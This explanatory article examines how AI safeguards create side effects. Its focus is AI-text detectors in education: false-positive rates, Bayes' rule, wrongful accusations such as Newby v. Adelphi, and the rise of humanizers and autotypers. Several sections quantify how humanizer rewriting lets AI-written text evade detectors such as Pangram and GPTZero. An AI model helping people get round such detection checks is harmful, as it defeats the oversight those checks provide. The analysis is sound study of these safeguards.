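# When AI safeguards have side effects: how fixes create new problems, and when a chain of fixes converges

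## Safeguards, side effects and chains of fixes

AI safeguards are tools and procedures added to a system to prevent, detect or limit harm from artificial intelligence. They include programs that estimate whether an AI wrote a text, filters that stop a chatbot from answering dangerous questions, and automated monitors that track what an AI does on a company's computers. All of them make mistakes and take resources to run, and some create new harms.

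Education provides an example of a chain of fixes. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, students began handing in essays it had written. Teachers turned to detectors, which estimate from a text's wording whether an AI wrote it. Software companies then sold "humanizers", which reword a chatbot's text so that detectors are less likely to flag it. Some teachers responded by asking for a writing log, a record of the keystrokes, pastes and revisions behind a document. Students can now use autotypers, which enter a finished text gradually so that the log looks as if a person typed it.

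The detector and the writing log form a short chain of fixes, a series of safeguards in which each later one addresses a failure or side effect of an earlier one. A side effect is a harm or burden that would not exist without the safeguard. If a detector flags an essay that a student wrote without help, the accusation that follows is a side effect. If the detector misses an essay written by a chatbot, that is a failure but not a side effect, because the student would have cheated even without the detector.

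A chain of fixes converges when the new harm from successive fixes shrinks enough that the total stays finite. Roughly, each fix must create less harm than it repairs. A long chain can still do little damage. Bacteria have been evolving resistance to antibiotics since the 1940s, and drug makers have had to keep finding new and more expensive ones. Even so, the computer scientist John McCarthy judged in Times Higher Education's *Silent revenge of the gypsy moth* (1996) that medicine was still ahead of the bacteria.

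### Earlier accounts of fixes that cause trouble

People argued about such fixes long before chatbots existed. *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018) traces the term "technological fix" to 1965 and to Alvin Weinberg, the longtime director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, who meant it as praise. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), Weinberg argued that social problems are hard because solving them means persuading many people to behave differently, whereas building a device takes far fewer decisions. He therefore looked for devices that would work with people as they are. His examples included the intrauterine device, which requires a woman to decide about contraception once rather than every day, and cars that protect drunk drivers in a crash. His boldest example was the hydrogen bomb, which he thought had made leaders too afraid for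 their own survival to start a large war.

Weinberg wrote that these solutions tend to be "incomplete and metastable, to replace one social problem with another". A metastable solution holds only until a large enough push upsets it. The peace that rested on the bomb was metastable partly because an aggressor would still have a great advantage, so Weinberg proposed a further technological fix, civil defence. He was comfortable with this chain of fixes. He conceded that technology would never replace social reform but thought it would give reform time to work. An AI detector is a technological fix in the same sense, because it makes cheating riskier without changing the reasons why students cheat.

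In *Why Things Bite Back* (1996), the historian Edward Tenner described "revenge effects", a narrower idea than side effects because a revenge effect cancels part of the benefit people wanted from the technology. Merrill's (1999) review, which shares the book's title, quotes Tenner's example that baldness from chemotherapy is not a revenge effect, but a second, equally lethal cancer is. Burglar alarms are a closer parallel to AI safeguards. Over three years in the early 1990s, Philadelphia's police received 157,000 calls from automatic security systems, and only 3,000 were real. Answering the false alarms took the equivalent of 58 full-time officers. The owners of the alarms were safer, but Tenner suspected that the alarms may have promoted crime elsewhere.

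Tenner sorted revenge effects into five forms. Some move a problem elsewhere, as when air-conditioned subway trains heat the platforms by as much as 10 degrees Fahrenheit (Publishers Weekly, *Why Things Bite Back*). Others lead people to repeat a task more often, complicate the task again in a new way, or fill up the room the technology had opened. "Regenerating" effects multiply the original problem. Patriot missiles that hit Iraqi Scuds over Tel Aviv during the Gulf War may have produced more destructive debris than the Scuds would have alone.

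Revenge effects often arise because people adapt. In *Why Things Bite Back*, an interview in Invention & Technology, Tenner recalled that early buyers of antilock brakes tended to be risk-takers who used the brakes to drive faster. He also suggested that a thief who can't hot-wire a car because of its alarm may instead take the car from its driver at gunpoint. The student who buys a humanizer adapts in the same way, with less at stake.

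System dynamics, a method of modelling how quantities in a system feed back on one another, offers a mechanism for how fixes create new problems. Peter Senge's *The Fifth Discipline* (1990) describes a pattern called "fixes that fail", which has two feedback loops. In the balancing loop, a problem prompts a fix, which reduces the problem. In the reinforcing loop, the same fix has a delayed consequence that adds to the problem and prompts more fixing. In one of Senge's examples, a company cuts maintenance to save money. Spending falls, but later the machines break down more often, costs rise, and the company is again under pressure to cut spending. The delay makes the pattern hard to recognise, because the manager who made the cut may have been promoted by the time the breakdowns start, and a successor takes the blame.

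### What kind of risk, and for whom

Feedback loops of this sort track the size of a problem but not who suffers from it. John Graham and Jonathan Wiener took up that question in *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), a book about health and environmental policy. They used "target risk" for the harm that a policy aims to reduce and "countervailing risk" for any harm that it increases. Esty's review of the book, *What's the Risk in Risk?*, sets out their four types of countervailing risk, all of which AI safeguards can produce. The types depend on whether the countervailing risk is of the same kind as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people.

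| | The new risk falls on the same people | The new risk falls on different people |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of risk | Risk offset: a company gives an AI monitor wide access so that it can spot break-ins, and an intruder gets in through the monitor | Risk transfer: a bank installs a detector for cloned voices, and fraudsters turn to the customers of banks that have none |
| Different kind of risk | Risk substitution: a school scans pupils' chats with an AI for signs of self-harm, and the pupils lose their privacy | Risk transformation: a safety classifier keeps a chatbot from helping anyone make a pathogen, and a vaccine researcher cannot get an answer |

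Cases from outside AI fit the same grid. Fuel-economy rules make driving cheaper, so people drive more and burn some of the fuel the rules saved, which is an offset. Putting less chlorine in the public water supply lowers drinkers' risk of cancer but raises their risk of infection, which is a substitution. When the United States stopped logging in large parts of the Pacific Northwest to protect the spotted owl, buyers imported cellulose from less sustainable sources in Siberia and Brazil, which moved the damage to other forests (Lofstedt and Schlag, 2016, *Risk-risk tradeoffs*). Police chases turn a risk of crime into a risk of car crashes for passers-by, which is a transformation. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, cites figures for California in 1994, when 8,074 chases killed 39 people, 12 of them innocent bystanders.

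The detector in education is hard to classify. If it exists to protect honest students, who would otherwise lose out to cheats, then a false accusation is a substitution, because honest students bear that harm too. If it exists to protect the university's reputation, the same accusation is a transformation. The choice matters because an average over all honest students can completely hide the harm of false accusations. Thousands of students each gain a little from fairer grading, while a few face a disciplinary hearing for something they did not do.

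Graham and Wiener thought that regulators often overlook countervailing risks because these fall outside their mandate or affect people with no voice in the decision. They also thought that better design could sometimes avoid the tradeoff between risks. Early airbags saved adults but killed some children. Making the airbags less powerful would have spared some of those children, but some adults would have died as a result. In *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, Wiener (2020) describes a better solution, which was to put children in the rear seat and fit airbags that adjust to the occupant. He calls this a "risk-superior" move because it reduces several risks together.

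### The terms of a yes-or-no test

Many AI safeguards are tests with two outcomes. A detector of AI-written text scores each essay and flags it or lets it pass. A safety classifier is a model that does the same with the requests an AI system receives and the answers it gives, and a monitor does it with an AI's actions. The usual terms for such a test appear below, illustrated with an invented detector that reads 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by a chatbot.

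| Term | Meaning | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The score at which the test flags a case | 70 out of 100 |
| False positive | An innocent case that the test flags | 18 of the 900 honest essays, a false-positive rate of 2% |
| False negative | A guilty case that the test misses | 20 of the chatbot's 100 essays |
| Sensitivity | The share of guilty cases that the test catches | 80 out of 100, or 80% |
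| Base rate | The share of all cases that are guilty before anyone runs the test | 100 out of 1,000, or 10% |

Raising the test's threshold generally means fewer false positives and more false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse. So no threshold eliminates both kinds of error unless the scores of honest and dishonest essays do not overlap.

The base rate is easier to forget. If the chatbot wrote 100 of the 1,000 essays, the detector flags 98 essays and is right on 80 of them. If the chatbot wrote only 10, the same detector at the same threshold catches 8 of them and wrongly flags about 20 of the 990 honest essays, so most of the students it flags are innocent. Philadelphia's burglar alarms had this problem on a large scale. They ran day and night, burglaries were rare, and 98% of the calls were false.

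### How large are side effects, usually?

Hardly anyone in these debates denies that safeguards have side effects. They disagree about how often the side effects are large enough to matter.

Optimists treat the side effects of safeguards as a normal drawback, and usually a small one. McCarthy used the example of airbags, which by 1996 had saved 1,500 lives and killed 22 infants. Engineers were already redesigning them. The redesign might also do some harm, but McCarthy expected the ratio of that harm to the 22 deaths to be the same as the ratio of 22 to 1,500. That is about a third of one death, and a further redesign would add even less. Despite his examples of revenge effects, Tenner was also hopeful, because people have more reason to watch for a revenge effect and change what they do as it grows.

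Some researchers who study risk tradeoffs hold a similar view. Whipple, in *Redistributing Risk*, wrote that many, if not most, safety measures work without conspicuously shifting risk elsewhere. In 1998, Wiener thought it "almost sure" that three decades of risk regulation had done more good than harm, though he granted that this is hard to test because nobody can observe what would have happened under different rules. Hansen, von Krauss and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs*, reviewed a large number of supposed tradeoffs and accepted only a few as real. For example, they found too little evidence that a ban on asbestos brake linings would cause more road deaths. Graham and Wiener replied that the review had selected its cases badly and had ignored a federal court's long discussion of the brakes. Critics have also accused tradeoff analysts of counting bad side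 effects but not good ones, and Lofstedt and Schlag, who favour such analysis, admit that there is some truth in this.

Pessimists start from cases in which a fix moved harm elsewhere or increased it. Lofstedt and Schlag describe one in which regulators in England required surgeons to remove tonsils with single-use instruments, for fear that reused ones might spread variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, the human form of mad cow disease. Several hundred patients suffered excess bleeding and one died, while the danger from reused instruments remained a statistical possibility that nobody had shown to be real. The regulators reversed the rule within a year.

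That chain was short because the regulators withdrew the fix, but such withdrawals may be the exception. Wiener observed that institutions that manage risk come under pressure to expand and multiply when their measures have side effects. This suggests that an organisation will often respond to a bad result by adding another rule or tool.

Even the airbag figures are less reassuring when split by seat. In the federal numbers that Wiener cites, driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, or one death for every 79 lives saved. Passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children, or one death for every five lives saved. McCarthy had compared the deaths of infants, who ride as passengers, with a total of lives saved that came mostly from the driver's seat. At one death for every five lives saved, the harm would still shrink with each redesign, but much more slowly,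 and children would be dying from a device that mainly saved adults.

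## How a detector's errors become false accusations

The harm an AI-text detector does to honest students depends on how often it flags their work and how their school responds. In tests on writing from before ChatGPT, some detectors flagged nearly every text and others almost none. Some universities treat a flag as a reason to talk to the student, while others have treated it as close to proof.

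### From words to a score

A detector has only the finished text to go on, so it looks for patterns that are more common in AI writing than in human writing. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) sorts detection methods into three families: token statistics, zero-shot comparisons and trained classifiers.

Token statistics build on the way a language model writes. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and it usually picks one of the likelier ones. A detector can run the same calculation on an essay that already exists. After "the results were statistically", a model gives "significant" a high probability and "delicious" a tiny one. Perplexity condenses these probabilities into one number for the whole text:

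perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave token i, given the tokens before it. The perplexity would be 2 if every token had a probability of one half, and 100 if every token had a probability of one in a hundred. Low perplexity means predictable wording, which counts as a sign of AI writing. According to the research group Epoch AI, the commercial detector GPTZero also uses "burstiness", or how much the predictability varies across a text.

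Perplexity is a flawed measure because some subjects produce predictable sentences whoever writes about them. Zero-shot detectors, which need no training on labelled examples, try to correct for this by comparing likelihoods instead of relying on one. Binoculars compares the probabilities that two language models give to the same text. Fast-DetectGPT checks whether the words in a text are more probable than alternatives a model might have generated in their place.

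Developers build a trained classifier by showing a neural network texts labeled "human" or "AI" and adjusting it until it can tell them apart. Pangram, another commercial detector, works this way. Its developers, Emi and Spero (2024), reduced its false positives with a method they call hard negative mining. They searched for human texts that the classifier wrongly flagged as AI, had a language model write a counterpart to each, and retrained the classifier with both.

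A classifier can learn whatever happens to separate its training examples. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, built classifiers from 30 measurable features of a text, such as its length and the variety of its vocabulary. The classifiers did well on the benchmark that supplied their training texts and much worse on texts from elsewhere, and the features that mattered most differed between benchmarks. In one benchmark, the human texts came largely from fiction and from writers deliberately disguising their style, so a classifier trained on it may be detecting fiction rather than human authorship.

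All three families measure style, and people can write in the style of a chatbot without using one. Lab reports, cover letters and five-paragraph essays follow conventions that language models have learned, so the next word is often easy for them to predict. Teachers reward these conventions. A careful student who opens each paragraph with a topic sentence, chooses standard phrases and removes every oddity can produce text that has low perplexity and resembles the AI-written examples used to train a classifier.

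### From a score to a verdict

Most detectors turn their measurements into a single score. Their error rates depend on the threshold chosen for flagging a text, and that choice can matter more than the method. *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces benchmark figures for GLTR, an early token-statistics detector. GLTR flagged all human-written texts at a threshold of 0.25, 99.3% at 0.5, 21% at 0.75, and 0.05% at 0.95.

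A careful user sets the threshold from data. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) scored a set of human-written abstracts and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of their scores, for a false-positive rate of 1%. That rate holds only for similar texts, and the same threshold might wrongly flag a much larger or smaller share of first-year history essays.

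A score of 90 out of 100 also doesn't mean there is a 90% chance the student cheated. That chance depends partly on how many students are cheating, which no one can tell from the essay.

### How many flags are right

Bayes' rule combines the two error rates with the base rate to give the probability that an AI wrote a flagged essay:

P(AI, given a flag) = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

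Suppose a university runs 10,000 essays through a detector with a sensitivity of 80%. The numbers are illustrative, though the base rates have some basis in survey data. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) cites a survey by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, in which 12% of UK undergraduates said in 2026 that they put AI-generated text straight into their submissions, up from 3% in 2024. These are shares of students, not essays, so they are only a rough guide.

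| Base rate | False-positive rate | AI-written essays flagged | Honest essays flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1% | 960 | 88 | 92% |
| 12% | 5% | 960 | 440 | 69% |
| 3% | 1% | 240 | 97 | 71% |
| 3% | 5% | 240 | 485 | 33% |

In the top row, AI wrote 1,200 essays and students wrote 8,800. The detector flags 960 of the AI essays and 88 of the student essays, so 960 of its 1,048 flags are correct. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it wrongly flags 440 student essays, and nearly a third of its flags are wrong.

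When cheating is more common, a flag is more likely to be correct, but the number of honest essays flagged barely falls. Among 10,000 essays, with a 1% false-positive rate, raising the share of cheating from 3% to 12% raises the share of correct flags from 71% to 92% but reduces the number of honest essays flagged only from 97 to 88. Both results are accurate, so supporters of detectors can cite the 92% and critics can cite the 88 false flags.

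The rule also gives how far a flag should change a teacher's mind. A flag multiplies the odds of AI use by the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. This ratio is 80 in the top row and 16 in the second. If a teacher checks only essays that already look suspicious, the odds start higher, so a flag is more likely to be right. But this works only if the suspicion is based on something other than stiff, generic prose, because such prose may also have raised the score.

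### What the false-positive rate really is

In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University published a test of seven detectors that critics still often cite. They used 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English exam. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the essays, as Do recounts, but they were far more accurate on essays by American pupils writing in their first language. The usual explanation is that people writing carefully in a second language use a narrower range of words and sentence patterns, which makes their text predictable. With a false-positive rate of 61% and the 80% sensitivity assumed above, a flag would raise the probability of AI use from 12% to just 15%.

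That result describes the detectors of 2023. It also comes from comparing two groups of writers, who may differ in their topics and training as well as their English. Park and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing manuscripts before and after professional editing. Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the three researchers, supplied 135,389 manuscripts by non-native speakers from 2018 to 2025, along with the edited versions. Each pair has the same author and content, so a change in score should come from the wording.

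The team ran 13 public detectors on the pairs. On unedited manuscripts from before ChatGPT, false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. All four token-statistics detectors flagged nearly all of these manuscripts. Among the zero-shot detectors, Binoculars flagged almost none and Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25.2%. The trained classifiers' rates ranged from 16.7% for MAGE to 93.1% for RoBERTa, an older open-source detector.

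The most extreme figures result largely from using a single threshold of 0.5 for every detector. At that threshold, GLTR flagged 99.9% of the manuscripts. It did much the same in the earlier benchmark, where a threshold of 0.95 almost eliminated its false positives, so no sensible university would run it at 0.5.

Editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false-positive rate from 25.2% to 31.6% but cut MAGE's from 16.7% to 7.6%. Heavier editing tended to produce bigger shifts. MAGE's average score fell by 0.03 for the most lightly edited fifth of manuscripts and by 0.21 for the most heavily edited fifth. Hiring an editor could therefore raise a student's risk of being falsely flagged by one detector and lower it with another.

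Editing by native speakers slightly raised the scores of detectors that measure predictability. This complicates the usual explanation that non-native writers attract false flags because of their limited vocabulary. If vocabulary alone were the problem, the scores should have fallen. Perhaps the editors removed small mistakes that had made the text less predictable. However, the amount of editing explained only a small part of the changes in score, and the changes were big enough to matter in practice for 7 of the 13 detectors. None of the 13 was a leading commercial product.

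Commercial detectors do much better in independent tests. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three of them on 1,992 passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés. RoBERTa wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of the same passages, depending on the genre. Epoch AI tested the detector versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages by 99 established writers, all from before 2022. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) used real application essays for an American master's programme, which are closer to student work and include three years of essays from before ChatGPT could have affected them.

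| False-positive rate on human text | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, range across genres | 0–0.75% | 0–2.4% | 0–2.2% |
| Isley and colleagues, range across years | 0–0.1% | 0.1–0.3% | Not tested |
| Epoch AI, all passages | 0% | 0% | 4% |

These are good results, with some qualifications. Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each detector using the same passages they tested it on, which makes the detectors look more accurate than they would on new passages. Epoch AI used default settings, but a detector that makes no errors on 495 passages could still have a true error rate of about 0.6%, and results from professional writers may not apply to first-year students. Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 errors were on fiction.

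The admissions essays are the most direct test of Liang's finding. Isley and colleagues found no sign that the false-positive rate was higher for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. But the applicants were applying to a competitive graduate programme, so their English was probably better than many undergraduates'. The researchers also counted only GPTZero's most confident "AI" verdicts. When they included less confident verdicts and texts labelled "mixed", meaning part human and part AI, GPTZero's false-positive rate rose to between 1% and 1.6% per essay. Pangram's rose to between 1.4% and 2.8% when they included "mixed" verdicts.

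Small error rates add up when a person submits many essays. Each applicant wrote about five, and the share who received at least one false flag from GPTZero was between 0.5% and 1.4%, even on the strict definition. If a student submits 40 essays during a degree, a rate of 1% per essay gives a one-in-three chance of at least one false flag, and a rate of 0.1% gives a chance of about 4%. These estimates assume the errors are independent, which they probably aren't, because a style that triggers a detector once is likely to trigger it again. In that case, fewer students would be falsely flagged than the estimates suggest, but some would be flagged several times.

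None of these three tests covered Turnitin, the detector used in many of the disputes between students and universities. Pudasaini and colleagues note that Turnitin reports a false-positive rate below 1% for whole documents and below 4% for single sentences. The evidence for Pangram cannot confirm those figures, because the two products may differ as much as any two detectors in the tests.

### Essays that AI has only polished

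The tests above used texts that were entirely human or entirely AI, but students often write an essay themselves and then ask a chatbot or a grammar tool to tidy it. In *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), GLTR flagged 7% of untouched human texts and 41% of texts in which a chatbot had made "extremely minor" changes. When another model made similarly light edits, Pangram flagged 43% of the texts and GPTZero flagged 65%. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) reports that no original published abstracts from 2013 to 2015 were flagged, but 38% to 80% of lightly AI-edited versions were.

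Such a flag is correct if the school bans all AI help, but it is a false accusation if the school allows students to fix their grammar with AI.

Scientific conferences that let reviewers polish their peer reviews with AI face this problem too. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) tested five detectors, counting "mixed" verdicts as human to give reviewers the benefit of the doubt. The detectors still flagged too many permitted reviews for a conference to use them fairly. Under a total ban, they would instead miss some violations, since Pangram labelled 74.7% of the polished reviews fully human and GPTZero labelled 10.5% fully human. Jabarian and Imas recommend that schools cap the false-positive rate at a very low level, partly so that light AI help goes unflagged, though more essays written wholly by AI may then get through.

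### From a flag to a hearing

A false positive becomes an accusation when somebody acts on it. At Washington State University, instructors could see Turnitin's AI score but students could not, so a student had no chance to explain a high score before the instructor saw it. In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, vice provost Davis (2026) gave this as one reason for ending the contract, and also described "growing distress and anger" among students over accusations based on false positives.

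Between 2023 and 2025, 33% of the university's hearing-board cases on AI use ended in a finding of "not responsible" because there was no evidence besides the detector's output. Some of these students may well have used AI, but the boards had too little evidence to decide against them. The figure measures how often an instructor's case rested on a score alone. The detector's false-positive rate can't be calculated from it, since most flags may never have led to a case. Davis described the rule against cases based only on a score as an existing policy, so it evidently did not stop instructors from bringing them, though it did protect students once they reached a hearing.

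Davis also wrote in the memo that Turnitin had probably flagged almost 1,485 human-written assessments in autumn 2024. This figure is an estimate, which Davis made by multiplying the 148,547 assessments that Turnitin had analysed by an assumed false-positive rate of 1%. Strictly, that rate applies only to work that students wrote themselves. If AI had written 12% of the assessments, the estimate would be about 1,300, and if the false-positive rate were 0.1% as well, it would be about 130. According to Do, Vanderbilt University made a similar calculation in 2023, estimating 750 false flags from 75,000 papers, before it switched off Turnitin's detector.

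### Newby v. Adelphi

Orion Newby, who is autistic, enrolled at Adelphi University in New York State in August 2024. He joined a $5,000-a-semester support programme for students with conditions such as his, Newsday reported. On 7 November he handed in an essay on Christianity and Islam that he had worked on with one of the programme's tutors. His professor gave it a zero, met with him on 20 November and reported him for a violation the same day. The report cited a Turnitin score of 100% and a writing voice that the professor did not associate with Newby or any other college student.

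The professor reported that Newby had admitted at the meeting to using Grammarly, a writing assistant with AI features, but Newby said he had mentioned help with grammar from a tutor. He denied using AI, and his parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which both rated it human-written.

On 3 December, the university's academic integrity officer notified Newby that his professor had found him responsible. The next day the professor wrote to Newby that he had expected the officer's team to reach its own decision, and suggested that Newby reply that AI had not written the essay. Each man seems to have left the decision to the other. Newby appealed to the same officer, who denied the appeal on 7 December. The penalty was only a plagiarism workshop, but a second offence could have led to suspension or expulsion.

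Newby sued in July 2025. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), Judge Randy Sue Marber of the state's Supreme Court, a trial court, annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to expunge his record. She held that the professor's email had undermined his own charge. Adelphi had also denied Newby the adviser he was entitled to under its rules, failed to consider the two contrary detector results, and let the officer who made the decision hear the appeal.

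Marber faulted Adelphi for ignoring the other detectors' results. She did not rule on whether those results were right, whether Turnitin is accurate, or whether AI wrote the essay. A clean result is weak evidence if the detector misses a lot of AI text, but a university that relies on one detector has little excuse for refusing to look at two others.

The law firm Steptoe contrasts the Adelphi case with *Yang v. Neprash*, which the University of Minnesota won in 2025 after expelling a doctoral student. No detector was involved. The professor had noticed that the student's exam answers did not match his earlier writing and contained ideas that the class had not covered. The student had detailed notice of the charges, an advocate, an appeal and a full chance to present evidence. In both cases the outcome depended largely on how the university had treated the student, so the detector's accuracy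 alone would not have decided the Adelphi case.

### Who bears the errors, and what defenders reply

Some honest students are more likely than others to be falsely flagged. Aformeziem's *Catching the wrong students* describes four case summaries about AI accusations that the ombudsman for higher education in England and Wales published in July 2025. Three of the cases involved international or second-language students, and the ombudsman wholly or partly upheld three of the four complaints. One student, who spoke English as a second language, told a panel about looking up synonyms on Google, and the panel recorded this as an admission of using AI to paraphrase. Another student, who is autistic, was cleared after Turnitin's detector flagged their human-written work for a second time. Four cases cannot show how common such mistakes are, but the repeat flag is what one would expect if the detector's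 errors depend on a person's writing style.

Newby's mother told Newsday the family had spent six figures on legal costs. Few students could spend that much to fight a penalty as small as a workshop, so most wrongful findings like this would probably never reach a court.

Defenders of detectors reply that no one should use a score alone. Turnitin told Newsday that its software is "designed to be one, but not the only, tool", and Adelphi argued in court papers that the professor had also drawn on the essay's content and his ten years of full-time teaching. This is a fair answer when the other evidence is independent of the score, but a weaker one when a teacher has already seen a score of 100% and then decides that the essay sounds like a chatbot.

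A better defence is that people also make mistakes, and without a detector they would have to guess. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge up to 100 essays each. Given one AI-written essay and one human essay, the officers would have identified the AI-written one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. GPTZero determined which essays counted as AI-written, so this figure measures the officers' agreement with GPTZero. The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for quality. A rejected applicant would never learn of that suspicion and could not appeal against it. Experience helps, but Davis cites research in which even experts had false-positive rates of 4% or more.

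Leaving AI use unchecked also harms honest applicants, who have to compete against AI-written essays. In 2025, 56% of the applicants studied by Isley and colleagues submitted at least one essay that GPTZero classed as AI-written, although all had signed a statement that they had not used AI. Jim Samuel, who researches AI at Rutgers University, told Newsday that avoiding false accusations is essential but that it would be "very counterproductive" if students learned they could get top grades with AI and face no consequences.

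Much of this defence depends on detectors still catching students who cheat. If humanizers cut the sensitivity in the earlier example from 80% to 20%, the detector would flag 240 AI-written essays instead of 960. It would still flag 88 honest essays, and the share of correct flags would fall from 92% to 73%.

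## How evasion and counter-evasion lengthen the chain

Detectors gave teachers a quick way to check many essays for chatbot text. The first came out in January 2023 and dozens have followed, according to the University of Kentucky's teaching centre, CELT. Universities differ on whether to use them. Kentucky has no licence for a detector, and CELT recommends against using one to assess students. Instructors at the University of Chicago may use the detector Pangram, but under the university's *Navigating Academic Integrity in the AI Landscape* they should also consider a student's earlier work and writing process.

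Detectors also gave two groups of students a reason to disguise their style: those who cheat, and honest students who fear a false flag.

### Humanizers

Undetectable AI, which sells a humanizer that rewords text a detector might flag, claimed more than 22 million users in March 2026. Karr and colleagues note that the company promises to refund the cost of a rewrite flagged as not human. Oman Observer's *Student cheating impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026) describes TikTok and YouTube videos, some of them unlabelled ads, that tell students they can let AI do their homework without getting caught.

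Honest students buy these tools too, because detectors sometimes flag legitimate essays. Many will pay $10 to $20 a month to scan their work before they submit it and reword whatever looks like AI. Other writers reword their own work. *Writers are now deliberately making mistakes* (Pal, 2026) describes people rethinking their vocabulary, sentence structure and punctuation because polished prose can pass for a chatbot's. Worse writing is a side effect of detectors, though readers who suspect AI without using any software probably contribute to it.

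Detectors also seem to upset students more than teachers. Gaba and De Cristofaro (2026), in *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education*, analysed 3,789 Reddit posts about AI in schools from December 2022 to December 2024. Posts that mentioned detectors were 13 percentage points more likely to express negative emotion than other posts. In student forums the gap was 19 points, but only 204 of the posts came from those forums. Students who have just been accused are also probably the most likely to post about detectors.

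Humanizing can damage a text. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, checked whether numbers, names and quoted phrases survived rewriting by 11 commercial humanizers. Each tool changed or dropped at least one such detail in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Some changes were harmless, because many of the quoted phrases were sample lines or terms, not anyone's actual words. For numbers and names alone, the range was 11% to 58%. These figures are rough, since each tool had only 20 relevant documents. Still, a student who humanizes an honest essay for protection could hand in a wrong date they never wrote.

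### What humanizing does to a detector

Karr and colleagues, at the University of Notre Dame, tested one humanizer, Undetectable AI, against two leading detectors, Pangram and GPTZero. They collected 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 from 2013 to 2015 and 336 from 2023 to 2025. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash make three new versions of each: the abstract polished on its own, the abstract polished with the full article as context, and a new abstract written from the article. They scored the originals and the AI versions with both detectors, put them all through the humanizer, and scored them again.

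| Share flagged at a threshold of 0.5 | Pangram, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0% | 0% | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Original, then humanized | 0.3% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 1.5% |
| Polished by AI | 64.4% | 37.6% | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| Polished by AI, then humanized | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| Written by AI from the article | 97.4% | 84.3% | 97.3% | 85.1% |
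| All three AI versions, then humanized | 1.5% | 4.0% | 3.4% | 3.9% |

Neither detector flagged any abstract from 2013 to 2015, and Pangram caught 97% of the abstracts that AI had written from the article. After the AI versions were humanized, both detectors missed at least 96% of them. An author who had AI polish an abstract and submitted the result therefore had a 38% to 80% chance of being flagged, compared with about 4% or less for one who had AI write the abstract and then humanized it.

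The table also suggests that honest writers who have used no AI gain nothing from a humanizer. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 306 older originals, but after humanizing, Pangram flagged one and GPTZero flagged four. For writers who used AI only to polish their prose, humanizing cut the risk of a Pangram flag from at least 64% to under 4%. If a school allows polishing but also runs a detector, even students who follow its rules have a good reason to buy a tool made for cheating.

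The flags on recent originals are harder to interpret, because nobody knows which of those authors used AI. Among these abstracts, Pangram flagged 26.6% in theology but only 2.1% in chemistry. Neither detector flagged any theology abstract from 2013 to 2015, so heavier use of AI by recent theologians would explain the gap at least as well as Karr and colleagues' explanation, that detectors are uneven across fields.

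The study's rates may not hold for student essays, because abstracts are short, formal and professionally written. The labels are proxies, since the researchers counted every original as human and every rewrite as AI. They used one humanizer on one setting and did not check whether its output kept the scientific meaning. Their "light" edit went well beyond fixing grammar, because the prompt asked Gemini to make each abstract sound better and more human-like. The researchers warn against treating the flag rate on polished text and the miss rate on humanized text as entries in one error table, because a polished abstract counts as the author's own work in the first rate and as AI text in the second.

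*Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It*, a lecturer's post, reports that Pangram rated as human all 278 reading responses that students wrote before ChatGPT. With a sample of that size, the true false positive rate could still be about 1%.

In the earlier example, a university had 10,000 essays, 12% of them written by AI, and a detector with a false-positive rate of 1%. If every student who cheats uses a humanizer that causes a 96% miss rate, the detector's sensitivity falls from 80% to 4%. It then flags 48 AI essays and still flags 88 human-written ones, so 65% of the flagged essays are false positives.

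That is close to the worst case. If only half the cheats humanize their essays, the detector catches 504 AI essays and 85% of its flags are correct. At this level of cheating, about 96% of cheats would have to humanize before most flags were wrong, but if AI wrote only 3% of the essays, 63% would be enough. Lowering the false-positive rate also helps a great deal. At 0.1%, the detector would wrongly flag about 9 essays, so 48 of its 57 flags would be right even if every cheat humanized. It would be fairly safe for honest students, but in that case it would miss 1,152 of the 1,200 AI essays.

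### Detectors of humanized text

Detector companies responded by trying to catch humanized text too. In *How Students Try to Avoid AI Detection*, a post on Pangram's website, Goldstein (2025) claims that the company's detector was more than 90% accurate on every humanizer it tested, but doesn't list them. Independent tests by Jabarian and Imas (2025) provide some support. Pangram still performed well against the humanizer StealthGPT, while other detectors' results varied from case to case.

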